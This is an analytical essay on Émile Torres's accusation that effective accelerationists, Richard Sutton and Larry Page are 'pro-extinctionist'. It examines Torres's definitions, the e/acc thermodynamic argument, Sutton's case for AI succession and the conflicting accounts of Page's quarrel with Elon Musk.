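# Émile P. Torres's charge that effective accelerationists and AI successionists are "pro-extinctionist"

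## What Torres means by pro-extinctionism, and how the argument runs

Pro-extinctionism is the philosopher Émile P. Torres's term for any view on which the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would be good, whether or not another kind of being replaces us. Some of these views are old and obscure, but since 2024 Torres has applied the term mainly to people who build, fund or promote artificial intelligence. Torres says these people accept that AI will replace humanity and either do not mind or look forward to it.

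Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, is a historian of ideas about human extinction. Their author page at The Nation, *Émile Torres* (2026), lists four books, the latest a history of the science and ethics of human extinction. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres recalls that from 2009 to 2019 they were an active member of the movement they now attack, and that for much of that time they called themself a transhumanist and a longtermist.

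Torres has made the charge against many people but repeatedly names three: Guillaume Verdon, Richard Sutton and Larry Page. Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", is the leading thinker of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and whose members want to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, is a computer scientist in the field of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Page co-founded Google, which owns the AI laboratory DeepMind. Torres attributes to all of them some form of AI successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that people should let it, or help it, take over.

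This charge is part of a larger one against a group of movements that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call TESCREAL. They coined the acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism (using technology to surpass human biology), extropianism (a libertarian transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that technical progress will soon become fast enough to rupture human history), cosmism (spreading into space and redesigning galaxies), rationalism (the outlook of a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (doing the most good possible) and longtermism (giving priority to the people who may live in the far future). Torres and Gebru treat the seven as one bundle, and Torres counts e/acc as a variant of it. Torres describes the bundle's shared dream as a civilisation of trillions of happy people, nearly all of them digital, spread across the universe.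 In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative.

### Terminal and final extinction

Torres's charge depends on a distinction that ordinary talk of extinction leaves out. In the Salon essay *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) distinguished terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors.

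Torres illustrates terminal extinction with a scenario in which genetic engineers produce a new species of posthumans over one or two generations. Posthumans are beings who descend from us or are made by us but are no longer human. In the scenario, they do not age, and their brains connect to the internet. Eventually the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* die out. This extinction is terminal but not final, because our species leaves successors. Extinction would be final if everyone stopped having children, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement urges, and nobody built or bred a replacement. Every final extinction is also terminal.

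The Salon essay also describes normative extinction, in which humanity has successors but they lack something they ought to have. An AI that killed everyone to make paperclips would be a successor of a sort, but most people in the TESCREAL movements would still call the result a catastrophe, because nothing they value would come after us. So, on Torres's reading, someone can fear AI intensely without being particularly attached to the human species.

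Torres compares two kinds of pro-extinctionism in *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, a Truthdig article written after a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. Torres identified the bomber as an efilist. Efilists (the name is "life" spelled backwards) hold that procreation is wrong and that death, in some versions even murder, can be justified because it prevents suffering. Their view rests on negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only moral duty is to minimise suffering. Efilists and negative utilitarians want final extinction because a lifeless world would contain no suffering, whereas any successor to humanity might suffer too. Silicon Valley pro-extinctionists would regard final extinction as a tragedy, but would accept or welcome terminal extinction once worthy successors exist. Torres classes the two together because neither group's preferred future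 includes *Homo sapiens*.

Some people in the second camp don't say that our species should die out. Torres calls their view extinction neutralism, meaning indifference to whether *Homo sapiens* survives once posthumans exist. The transhumanist Ben Goertzel accepts that "legacy humans" might persist into a posthuman era. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord writes that reaching our full potential would probably mean becoming something beyond present humanity, but he never says that the old species should then die out. Torres places nearly all TESCREAL adherents between neutralism and outright pro-extinctionism, and argues that the two views are equivalent in practice.

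### How the charge took shape

Torres did not yet use the term "pro-extinctionist" in the Salon essay of 11 June 2023. The essay was a reply to a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent AI scientists and executives, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Torres answered that adherents of the tradition behind the statement care about final and normative extinction but not, ultimately, about terminal extinction. Torres gave Page as an example but did not mention Sutton or e/acc.

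Torres turned to e/acc six months later, in the Truthdig essay *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* of 14 December 2023. OpenAI's board had just fired and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the press was presenting the affair as a war between accelerationists and effective altruists. Torres called it a family dispute. The camps disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether governments should regulate it, but they picture almost the same future. Torres also objected that Verdon plainly slides from what is the case to what ought to be. Verdon starts from a physical theory on which life and intelligence help the universe use up energy, and concludes that people ought to build AI and spread through space to speed this along. Torres did not use the term "pro-extinctionist" or name Page or Sutton in the essay.

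Other people were already using similar language. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (November 2023) held that embracing acceleration "means embracing extinction" and called its supporters extinctionists. Late that year, Elon Musk posted that the real battle was between "the extinctionists and the humanists".

*Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, published in Truthdig on 4 April 2024, is the first of Torres's essays to both use the word "pro-extinctionism" and cover all three targets. Torres went through the views of Page, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Sutton, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and the e/acc leaders, and then placed everyone mentioned on "the spectrum of 'pro-extinctionism'". Torres had introduced the group as people who "aren't bothered" by the possibility of human extinction, some of whom hope to bring it about. The label therefore covered both the unconcerned and the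 enthusiastic from the start. Torres did not give the lack of concern a separate name until the essay on the Palm Springs bombing (19 June 2025).

In *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* (Truthdig, 25 April 2025), Torres distinguished predicting a digital future from endorsing one. The article's examples include Page and Sutton but not e/acc. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, published later on the website Tech Policy Press, Torres (2025) used "digital eugenics" to mean the wish to do away with biology altogether, whether by uploading human minds to computers or by building separate AIs to replace us. Torres also argued that pro-extinctionism had moved close to the mainstream, and that its adherents hide it by defining "humanity" to include posthuman descendants and by saying "extinction" when they mean only final extinction.

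The two tricks are the same, because if "humanity" already includes our successors, the extinction of humanity is final extinction. "Trick" may be the wrong word, since the longtermists Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill state their broad definition openly in the paper that uses it. The complaint applies to people who campaign against extinction while holding that definition. It applies much less to Sutton or Page, whom Torres faults for saying openly that AI should succeed us.

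Torres (2025) gave a narrower definition in *Call for Abstracts*, an October 2025 notice inviting papers for a journal issue. It defined Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism as the normative view that artificial general intelligence or some other posthuman "ought to replace our species in the coming decades". Torres said that Page, Sutton and various effective accelerationists had endorsed this view "or something similar". Someone who merely does not mind being replaced would fall outside the definition, though "something similar" might cover them.

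A year later, Torres worried that the public was focusing too narrowly on successionism. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, a newsletter post of 6 October, Torres (2026) argued that successionism is only one type of pro-extinctionism. Successionists would build autonomous AIs from scratch and let them displace us. Many others want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, and object strongly to handing the world to AIs built from scratch. Torres divided the programme into two steps, first creating or becoming posthumans and then replacing humanity with them. People who accept both steps hold the replacement view, while those who want only the first, with humans and posthumans living side by side, hold the coexistence view, which Torres finds wholly implausible.

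### The argument in steps

The essays give the argument in pieces. In order, it runs like this:

1. By human extinction most people mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, which is terminal extinction.
2. So anyone who thinks terminal extinction would be good is a pro-extinctionist, even if they want successors to follow.
3. Effective accelerationists, Sutton and Page want AI to surpass humanity soon, and would let it take over the running of the world.
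4. Posthumans in charge of the world would have no need of *Homo sapiens* and better uses for the resources it consumes, so the species would almost certainly die out.
5. Effective accelerationists, Sutton and Page regard that outcome as good, or at least as no great loss.
6. Therefore effective accelerationists, Sutton and Page are pro-extinctionists.

Steps 1 and 2 are about what words mean. They are reasonable, but *'Humanity'*, a philosophical paper on the term, argues that what people take humanity to mean depends on what they value about humans, so no definition is quite neutral. Steps 3 and 5 are claims about what particular people believe, and readers can check them against what those people have written and said. Step 4 is a prediction about posthumans.

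The phrase "or at least as no great loss" is the weak point in the argument, because step 2 covers only people who think terminal extinction would be good. If someone says that the world would be better with AI in our place and humanity gone, the conclusion follows without step 4. If someone is merely indifferent, Torres needs both step 4 and the claim that being indifferent to a near-certain extinction is as bad as favouring it. Torres (2025) makes this reliance explicit in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*. The paper defines pro-extinctionism as the view "that our species should go extinct", and it includes leading transhumanist and longtermist views on the grounds that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive under posthuman rule. This classifies a view by the result Torres expects from it, which may differ from the result its holders expect.

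### Inevitable or desirable

In the Truthdig essay of April 2025, Torres distinguished a descriptive claim about the digital future, which concerns what will happen, from a normative one, which concerns what should happen. The descriptive claim is that digital beings will replace biological ones within decades. Torres argued that almost everyone in Silicon Valley accepts this, because almost everyone there assumes that nothing can stop technological progress, but that only some add the normative claim that the replacement would be good and that we should help bring it about.

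The charge of pro-extinctionism requires a normative claim in favour of human extinction, since people can predict extinction without wanting it. A doctor who tells a patient that an illness is fatal does not want the patient to die, and Torres grants in the April 2024 essay that our species will disappear anyway in the very long run. Page makes a value judgement when he calls digital life "desirable". Sutton makes both kinds of claim, calling succession inevitable and urging people to embrace it.

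The claim "we should not resist" is harder to classify. It sounds normative, and Torres treats it that way, but a speaker might advise against resistance because it is futile, not because the outcome is good. We have to look at the speaker's reasons to tell which is meant.

In the April 2025 essay, Torres illustrated the descriptive belief with Musk's post that humanity increasingly appears to be "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a larger one). By late 2026 Musk was using the same image in approving terms, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition" for such a bootloader. Torres (2026), in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, concluded on 3 December that Musk now seems to share Page's view.

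### The academic classification, and the question of consent

Torres's scholarly work defines the term more precisely. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, an article in the Canadian Journal of Bioethics, Torres (2025) divides extinction into a process, Going Extinct, and the state that follows, Being Extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but they disagree about Being Extinct.

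Three views of human extinction can be compared on a graph showing how bad a catastrophe is as its death toll rises. On all three, the line climbs until the toll reaches 100 per cent. On an equivalence view, which Torres holds with some qualifications, the line then goes flat, because the badness of extinction lies entirely in the dying. On a further-loss view, it jumps, because the last person's death also means the loss of every future life, along with art, science and whatever else depends on us. On a pro-extinctionist view, it turns down, because Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist, although "better" need not mean "good".

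A pro-extinctionist, in Torres's sense, must consider a world without *Homo sapiens* better than a world with it, which an extinction neutralist by definition does not. Expecting our species to end, or being indifferent to whether it does, is not enough.

In the article, Torres classifies transhumanists and longtermists as further-loss theorists, because they think the loss of humanity, including its successors, would be enormous. Torres adds only in the footnotes that some of these views count as pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means *Homo sapiens* alone, and that one "might wish" to classify versions of the TESCREAL ideologies that way. The same person can therefore fall into two categories, depending on the definition. Torres is much more cautious here than in the Truthdig essay from the previous year.

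In the article, Torres also finds that most pro-extinctionists reject any method of ending our species that would cause suffering, cut lives short or violate people's rights. The philosopher David Benatar, who holds that existence always harms the one who exists, accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people choose to have no children, and rejects a "killing-extinction". The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement agrees. Exceptions include the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for exterminating humanity with engineered pathogens, and the efilists who say they would press a button to end all life.

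In April 2024 Torres distinguished accelerationists from most pessimists and radical environmentalists, who insist that extinction be voluntary. Torres argued that the accelerationist view is "perfectly compatible" with AIs taking over against our will, perhaps violently, because it holds that the takeover is coming however much anyone protests. But a view can be compatible with violence simply because its holders never discuss it. The difference Torres identifies is that Benatar requires consent and the accelerationists, as Torres reads them, do not.

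## What effective accelerationists and Richard Sutton have said in their own words

Verdon announced effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022 and later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". It caught on anyway, and according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, its early supporters included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. Some supporters just added "e/acc" to their online names. They didn't have to accept a creed to do that, so Verdon's statements, though good evidence of his own views, are weak evidence of what others who use the label believe.

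### The thermodynamic argument

Verdon and a colleague set out the theory in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a long list of bullet points. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. Verdon takes it to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
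2. Living things replicate because more copies use up energy faster. Evolution is a special case of the same principle.
3. Intelligence helps organisms find patterns that lead to resources, so it does the same work on a shorter timescale. Consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that distributes resources among them. Markets do this better than planners, whose models are too crude and whose rules suppress the variety that adaptation needs.
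5. People should therefore speed the process up by building more powerful technology, leaving markets free and spreading into space, where most of the usable energy is.

Verdon calls this "climbing the Kardashev gradient", after a scale that ranks civilisations by their energy use. A type 1 civilisation uses all the energy of its planet, type 2 all the energy of its star, and type 3 all the energy of its galaxy. Ord estimates that humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the planet could supply.

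The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. It gives the ratio between the probability of a process and the probability of the same process run backwards. This ratio is e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very unlikely to run in reverse, which is why smashed eggs don't reassemble. But the theorem does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use. To rank them, Verdon needs England's theory, which Torres called highly speculative in the December 2023 Truthdig essay. Verdon also has to extend the theory from living things to economies, which Torres points out England never does.

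Torres's main objection would apply even if the physics were right. Steps 1 to 4 describe what happens, while step 5 is about what people should do. Verdon and his colleague make this shift in a single bullet point of the *Notes*, where they write that e/acc aims to acknowledge the adaptive principle and "help its acceleration". They don't say why anyone should help. They talk of following the "will of the universe", but the universe has no will, and a natural tendency can be bad. A commenter on the *Notes* made this point by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

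A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that supporters respond that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if nothing can slow the process down, accelerationists don't need a movement to speed it up and have no reason to worry about regulation.

Verdon could escape the objection by adding a premise about what is valuable, and sometimes he does. Torres quotes him and a colleague writing that the loss of consciousness in the universe would be "the absolute worst outcome". If consciousness is what matters, the case for spreading it no longer rests on what the universe favours. But spreading consciousness could conflict with using energy. If unconscious machines used energy faster than conscious beings, the physics would favour the machines, and by Verdon's own values the result would be a disaster. The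 *Notes* address this in one line, which asserts without evidence that "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage.

### Verdon on humans

Torres accurately quotes Verdon and his colleague's statement that e/acc has no "particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as brain tissue or silicon. But even in this early text, they attributed post-humanism to only some accelerationists. In the next bullet point, they wrote that "parts of e/acc", including Verdon, consider themselves "post-humanists" because they think consciousness will have to move to non-biological materials to reach the stars.

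Other bullet points dismiss attachment to the human form. Verdon and his colleague predict that we will one day look back on this attachment as we now look back on geocentrism. They add that we would not exist if every ancestral species had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself". But the older species can survive such a fork, and they never write in the *Notes* that humans should die out.

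Torres quotes another line less carefully. In December 2023 they wrote that accelerationists define the "technocapital singularity" as the "asymptotic limit" of extracting free energy and converting it to utility. This combines two consecutive bullet points in the *Notes*. In the first, the singularity is the limit of the "dynamical adaptation process", while the words about free energy come from the second, on the will of the universe. The change is small, since Verdon thinks adaptation consists largely of capturing energy, but it makes e/acc sound more single-minded than the original does.

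Verdon was blunter in a December 2022 Twitter exchange, which Torres quotes in their April 2024 Truthdig essay. Someone asked him whether the movement's goal of preserving "the light of consciousness" meant that the consciousness need not be "human in essence". Verdon replied "Yes. Correct" and added that he was personally working on moving that light to "inorganic matter".

This shows that Verdon would count a universe of conscious machines as a success, but not that he would prefer it to a universe of machines and humans. Torres goes further when they write that, for e/acc, conscious machines spreading through the universe would be "all that matters", even if *Homo sapiens* disappeared. Torres's inference is reasonable, but Verdon's reply was about what the goal requires, and he might have other goals.

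In a 2023 podcast interview, Verdon described loyalty to "team human" as the widest of several in-group preferences, after family, tribe and nation, that people have for genetic reasons. He said that if you care only about your own team, "there's no guarantee that you always win". He doubted that humans are the final form of life, because they are badly adapted to space, and concluded that it would be "some other form of life that takes to the stars". Most of this is prediction, but Verdon makes a value judgement when he treats caring about humanity in particular as a bias to be explained.

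Verdon has also put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero". He describes e/acc's aim as minimising existential risk "to life itself, as a whole". If he means the same kind of risk in both places, he would not count a future in which machines flourish and humans die out as a catastrophe, and his estimate is reassuring only about what Torres calls final extinction.

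The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (2023), made a stronger accusation than Torres did. He wrote that Verdon supports actions that Verdon himself thinks would probably kill everyone, and is fine with that. A defender quoted in the comments replied that Verdon does not expect AI to murder humanity, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and that e/acc trusts markets to produce well-behaved AI without any special effort. Neither Mowshowitz nor the defender thinks Verdon gives humans a special place.

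The remarks by Verdon that Torres quotes all date from 2022 and 2023, so they are evidence of what he believed then.

### Are the denials marketing?

Other accelerationists have denied wanting to replace humans. Tan posted in the summer of 2023 that e/acc is not "replace humans with robots", and that "more tech means more humans, more prosperity, but also more AIs". The e/acc newsletter answered no to the question "Do you want to get rid of humans?" and added that "human flourishing is one of our core values". Andreessen wrote that the "techno-capital machine", roughly the combination of technology and markets, "may be the most pro-human thing there is".

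Torres suggested that such claims "might just be marketing", because at other times e/acc members have left humans out of their vision. For instance, the newsletter's writers said in another issue that e/acc "isn't human-centric" and that any flourishing consciousness is good.

The suggestion would gain support if the same people said one thing in public and another in private, or if the denials began only after the blunter statements had caused trouble. In March 2023 the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders in a public Twitter discussion, "You are freaking people out", and warned them that powerful people were watching. Tan's denial came a few months later. The movement therefore had a motive to soften its language, but it would have had the same motive to correct a misunderstanding, so the timing is only weak evidence.

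There is better evidence on the other side, since most of the inconsistency is between different people. Torres quotes nothing by Tan or Andreessen that welcomes a future without humans, and neither is responsible for Verdon's posts. Mowshowitz cited surveys in which perhaps 15 per cent of those who accept the e/acc label endorsed the position he attributed to Verdon. If that is roughly right, most accelerationists who say they don't want humanity replaced are sincere. Some do accept replacement. The essayist in Palladium described meeting "honest extinctionists", who expect AI to take over humanity's niche and think we "might as well accelerate into it".

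The newsletter's two statements are consistent, because a person can count human flourishing as one core value among several and still deny that humans are at the centre of things. The newsletter's question is also easier to answer than Torres's, because someone who would not mind if humans disappeared can truthfully say that they don't want to get rid of humans. Tan's post is the stronger denial, because a future with more humans rules out human extinction.

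Verdon and Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, have repeatedly said that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare, which would be odd if they were indifferent to human survival. Bayeslord called the work "reliability engineering" and said it was valuable. Such statements are easy to make, and they would be stronger evidence if the founders accepted some delay for the sake of human safety. Accelerationists generally oppose regulation that would impose a delay, but many of them also think that competition between many AIs is the best protection against a dangerous one, so their opposition is poor evidence that they don't care what happens to people.

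### Sutton's argument for succession

Sutton reached a similar position without the thermodynamics. He gave a talk called "AI Succession" at a conference in Shanghai in July 2023, and set out his argument in steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
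3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to create superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
5. So succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

Step 1 describes the present, and the others are predictions. None of the steps is a recommendation, and Sutton told Patel that the possible outcomes include bad ones. None of the steps mentions extinction either. The conclusion is about who will have power, and a species can lose power without dying out. Chimpanzees still exist under human domination, though their situation is a poor one.

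Sutton predicts that nobody will stop succession, but he also urges people not to set up the kind of control that might stop it. Succession is inevitable only if step 1 holds, because governments that agreed to control AI jointly might stop researchers at step 3. Sutton hopes that governments will not try. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk he gave on 10 February 2026, he wrote that we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralised cooperation.

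Sutton follows his predictions with recommendations. In the same abstract, he wrote that one can see AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step" and that people who see it this way should embrace it. China Daily reported that in Shanghai in September 2025 he listed the four premises and then said, "We should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure." Torres's objection to Verdon also applies here. If something is inevitable, trying to prevent it may be a waste of effort, but that is no reason to be proud of it.

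Sutton gave Patel two separate reasons to take pride in AI. He said that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities, which have pursued it for thousands of years. He also said that AI begins a new age from "the point of view of the universe". In his account, plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds can be understood and therefore changed deliberately, and they can design other minds. Sutton considers the age of designed minds the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life.

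Patel accepted all four premises but did not find them as reassuring as Sutton did. He pointed out that calling AIs our offspring would not settle the matter, since we would worry about handing power even to future humans if we expected them to be Nazis. He added that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind of change to expect. Sutton replied that most people already have little control over the world, that its present state is "pretty bad", and that we should not feel entitled to have things our way because we were here first. These are reasons to be open to change in general, but they don't answer Patel's question of how to make this particular change good for humans. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are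 any universal values that everyone can agree on.

### Sutton on human extinction

Sutton has been asked about extinction more directly than Verdon, and his answers go further. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he asked the audience of a 2015 talk to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, and then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". His question describes a much milder outcome than his scenario, since humans could survive without being the final form of intelligent life. He told Jacobin, "Biological extinction, that's not the point." He said the light of humanity, by which he meant our understanding, intelligence and consciousness, "can go on without meat humans".

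In 2025 David A. Price of the Wall Street Journal asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces his answer. Sutton said that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", he said, "I think it would be OK." This is his most extreme statement, because the question was about killing. It is also conditional, since Sutton could imagine a time when we are no longer the most interesting part of the universe but did not say that we are holding it back now. Frank Landymore reported the same interview in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The headline is wrong about Sutton, who expressed no hope that this would happen and gave his views openly to a newspaper.

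Some of Sutton's remarks are milder. Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reported that Sutton argued in June 2023 that people should one day grant advanced AIs autonomy and work with them towards an inclusive future, which sounds like coexistence. In the interview with Patel, Sutton suggested that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people" and called this a very important point. The remark counts against Torres's claim that accelerationists do not insist on consent, but Sutton introduced it with "maybe", and it is hard to see how people could refuse a succession that he considers inevitable.

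In the April 2024 essay, Torres uses short quotations from Sutton. Two of them, that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" succession, match Jacobin's quotations from July 2023 except for one bracketed word. Torres also writes that Sutton described the coming "new world run by AIs" as "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad", but the words about a new world are Torres's own, so the quotation doesn't show what Sutton was describing. Torres's summary leaves out Sutton's hope for an inclusive future and the augmented humans who appear in the 2025 version of his argument, which makes him seem more certain that humans will have no place.

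Another part of the summary understates Sutton's enthusiasm. Torres explains Sutton's advice as "Don't fight against it, because it cannot be stopped", which makes Sutton sound resigned. Sutton's references to pride and adventure show that he welcomes succession, and quoting them would have strengthened Torres's case.

Both men are indifferent to whether minds are biological. Sutton also accepts that AI may displace humans, and his remark to Jacobin is close to a definition of extinction neutralism. Verdon expects some other form of life to inherit the stars, but nobody in the exchanges Torres quotes asked him how he would feel if humans died out. Neither man says in these statements that he wants humans to disappear or that the world would be better without them. Sutton comes closest in his answer to Price, where his view depends on whether humans are in the universe's way.

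## What others report about Larry Page and about how common the view is

The evidence about Larry Page is weaker than the evidence about Verdon and Sutton because it consists of other people's accounts of private conversations, mainly an argument he had with Elon Musk at a party in California. Page did not respond to the Wall Street Journal's request for comment for its 2025 essay on people untroubled by the prospect of AI replacing humans.

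### The sentence about digital life

Torres's case against Page depends heavily on one sentence. In the April 2025 Truthdig essay, Torres wrote that Page "contends" that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" for the cosmos, and that freeing digital minds will almost certainly turn out well. Torres put the whole sentence in quotation marks, as if Page had said it.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who was at the party, wrote the famous sentence. In *Life 3.0* (2017), he recalled that Musk and his then wife hosted the party in the Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. After cocktails, Page and Musk began a long debate about AI, and a growing circle of guests listened into the early hours. Tegmark wrote that Page passionately defended "the position I like to think of as digital utopianism", which he then defined in the famous sentence. The only word he quotes from the argument is "specieist",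 Page's name for someone who treats life forms as inferior because they are made of silicon.

So the word "desirable", which makes the sentence a value judgement, is Tegmark's. It is probably a fair summary, because Tegmark also reports that Page thought life should spread through the galaxy and would have to be digital to do so. But we can't learn much about Page's exact view from the wording of someone else's summary.

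Other writers have also failed to separate Tegmark's account from Page's own words. Landymore credited Tegmark's book but wrote that Page "argued" the quoted words. Slashdot misdated the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out.

The rest of Tegmark's account is more favorable to Page than Torres's use of it suggests. Tegmark sorts people by when they expect human-level AI and whether they think it will be good for humanity, and his digital utopians think it is coming and is virtually guaranteed to be good. Musk kept asking Page why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything we care about. Tegmark doesn't record Page's answer or say whether the future Page had in mind included humans. If it did, Page was an optimist, perhaps a reckless one, and the charge of pro-extinctionism fails.

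Over dinner that evening, Page called the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious a red herring. If he meant that a universe of unconscious machines would be just as good, his view was more extreme than that of Verdon and Sutton, who both want consciousness to continue, whatever it runs on. But he may only have meant that a machine doesn't need to be conscious to be capable.

### Four versions of the quarrel

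At least three other accounts describe the quarrel or conversations like it. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, reports that Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk himself had described the falling-out for the biography. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), in the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 80 people, including two of the party guests. Musk told the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded in 2015. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes the most damaging part of his testimony.

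| Account | Basis | Date and place | What Page reportedly said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | He was there | 18 July 2015, Napa Valley | Digital life is the next step in cosmic evolution, and freeing it will almost certainly turn out well. Musk is "specieist". |
| Isaacson | Musk's recollections | Musk's 2013 birthday party, Napa Valley | Machines that surpassed humans would simply be the next stage of evolution. Musk is a "specist". |
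| Metz and colleagues | Interviews, two of them with guests | July 2015, Napa Valley | Humans will merge with machines. Many kinds of intelligence will compete, and the best will win. Musk is a "specieist". |
| Musk's testimony, in Dawn | Musk, under oath | "Discussions" with Page, no date given | If AI wiped out all humans, that "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk is a "speciesist". |

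The 2015 date is better supported than 2013. Tegmark gives the exact day, and Metz and colleagues identify the occasion as Musk's 44th birthday. In his testimony, Musk also dated an argument with Page to 2015, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. The date matters because Isaacson presents the quarrel as a reason for Musk's dismay when he heard, at the end of 2013, that Google planned to buy DeepMind, and an argument in 2015 can't have caused that.

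Musk and Page may have had two quarrels. Isaacson says that Musk often stayed at Page's house and raised the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" in their late-night conversations. If Musk has confused several of these conversations, a remark he attributes to Page could come from any of them, and most had no other witnesses.

All four accounts include the insult, so Page almost certainly accused Musk of favouring his own species. We can infer that Page thought digital minds could matter as much as human ones, but not that he thought humans dispensable. People who accuse meat-eaters of speciesism want better treatment for animals, and few want humanity to disappear.

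The accounts differ most about extinction. In Isaacson's version, Musk warned that AI might make our species "irrelevant or even extinct", but Page replied only about machines surpassing us in intelligence or consciousness, and we could survive being surpassed. In the version by Metz and colleagues, Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page insisted that his utopia should be pursued. He might have accepted the risk or denied that it existed. His forecast that humans would merge with machines suggests that he expected us to be part of the future in some form, although Torres would still count this as terminal extinction if no unmerged humans remained.

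Musk's testimony is the only account in which Page says that human extinction would be fine. Tegmark was writing a book about whether AI would be good for humanity, so he had good reason to include such a remark if he had heard it. He didn't include one, which suggests that Page either didn't say it at the party or said it when Tegmark was out of earshot. Page could still have said it to Musk in private.

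### What the witnesses had at stake

Musk had a good deal to gain from the story about Page. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose as a non-profit. Portraying Page as reckless helped Musk explain why he had wanted a charity. "What would be the opposite of Google?" he asked in court. "An open-source non-profit." OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had simply lost a power struggle and now ran a competitor, xAI. Musk acknowledged on the stand that xAI is a for-profit company (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

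Musk also had a personal grievance. According to Metz and colleagues, he called the insult "the last straw". In court, he said that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google to OpenAI. Both accounts may be true, but in the second, Page ended the friendship because Musk had hired one of Google's employees.

None of this shows that Musk invented the remark. Courthouse News reported that he testified in a monotone and became most animated when he talked about Page, which suggests that the quarrel still matters to him. But Axios called the story "oft-told", and people tend to make stories more striking as they retell them. Even under oath, he could honestly misremember a conversation from about a decade earlier.

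A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and he planned to appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). The verdict isn't evidence either way, because the case was about what OpenAI's leaders had done with the non-profit, and the jurors could reject it without deciding what Page had said.

Tegmark is a more detached witness, but not a neutral one. He had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, and Musk had pledged money for its research programme six months before the party. But he also writes about Page with obvious affection and calls his defence of digital utopianism eloquent. Metz and colleagues do not name the two guests they interviewed, so we can't tell whose side they were on.

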